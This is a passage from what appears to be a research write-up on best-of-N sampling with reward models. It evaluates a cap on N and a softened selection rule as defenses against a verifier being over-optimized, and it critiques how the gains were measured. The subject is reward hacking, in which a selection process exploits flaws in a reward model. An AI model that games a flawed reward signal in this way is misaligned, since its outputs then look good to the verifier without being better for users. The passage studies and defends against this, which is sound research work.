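The six combinations account for essentially all of the cap's gain, since an average gain of 9.24 points on six combinations works out to 0.85 points across all 65. The gain remained significant for four of the six after a correction for testing many combinations. The 9.24-point figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers identified the six from the same prompts on which they measured the gain.

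The two defenses perform almost equally well, probably because they often do the same thing. Four of the six reward models did best at N = 1, so the cap bypasses them. Setting λ to 0 in the softened rule does the same. For those four, the gain comes from switching off a harmful verifier, and a developer would do better to replace the verifier.

The evidence clearly supports the fourth outcome, a search stopped early. Of the tests described here, this one follows the protocol most closely, with a fixed pool, separate prompts for tuning and testing, and a rival defense tested on the same candidates. However, it mixes four generators and uses one cap for all of them. A separate cap for each generator would be a better test, given how differently Eurus behaved on two of them. The pools also stop at 32 candidates, so leaving a combination uncapped means only that there was no evidence for drawing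 fewer than 32.
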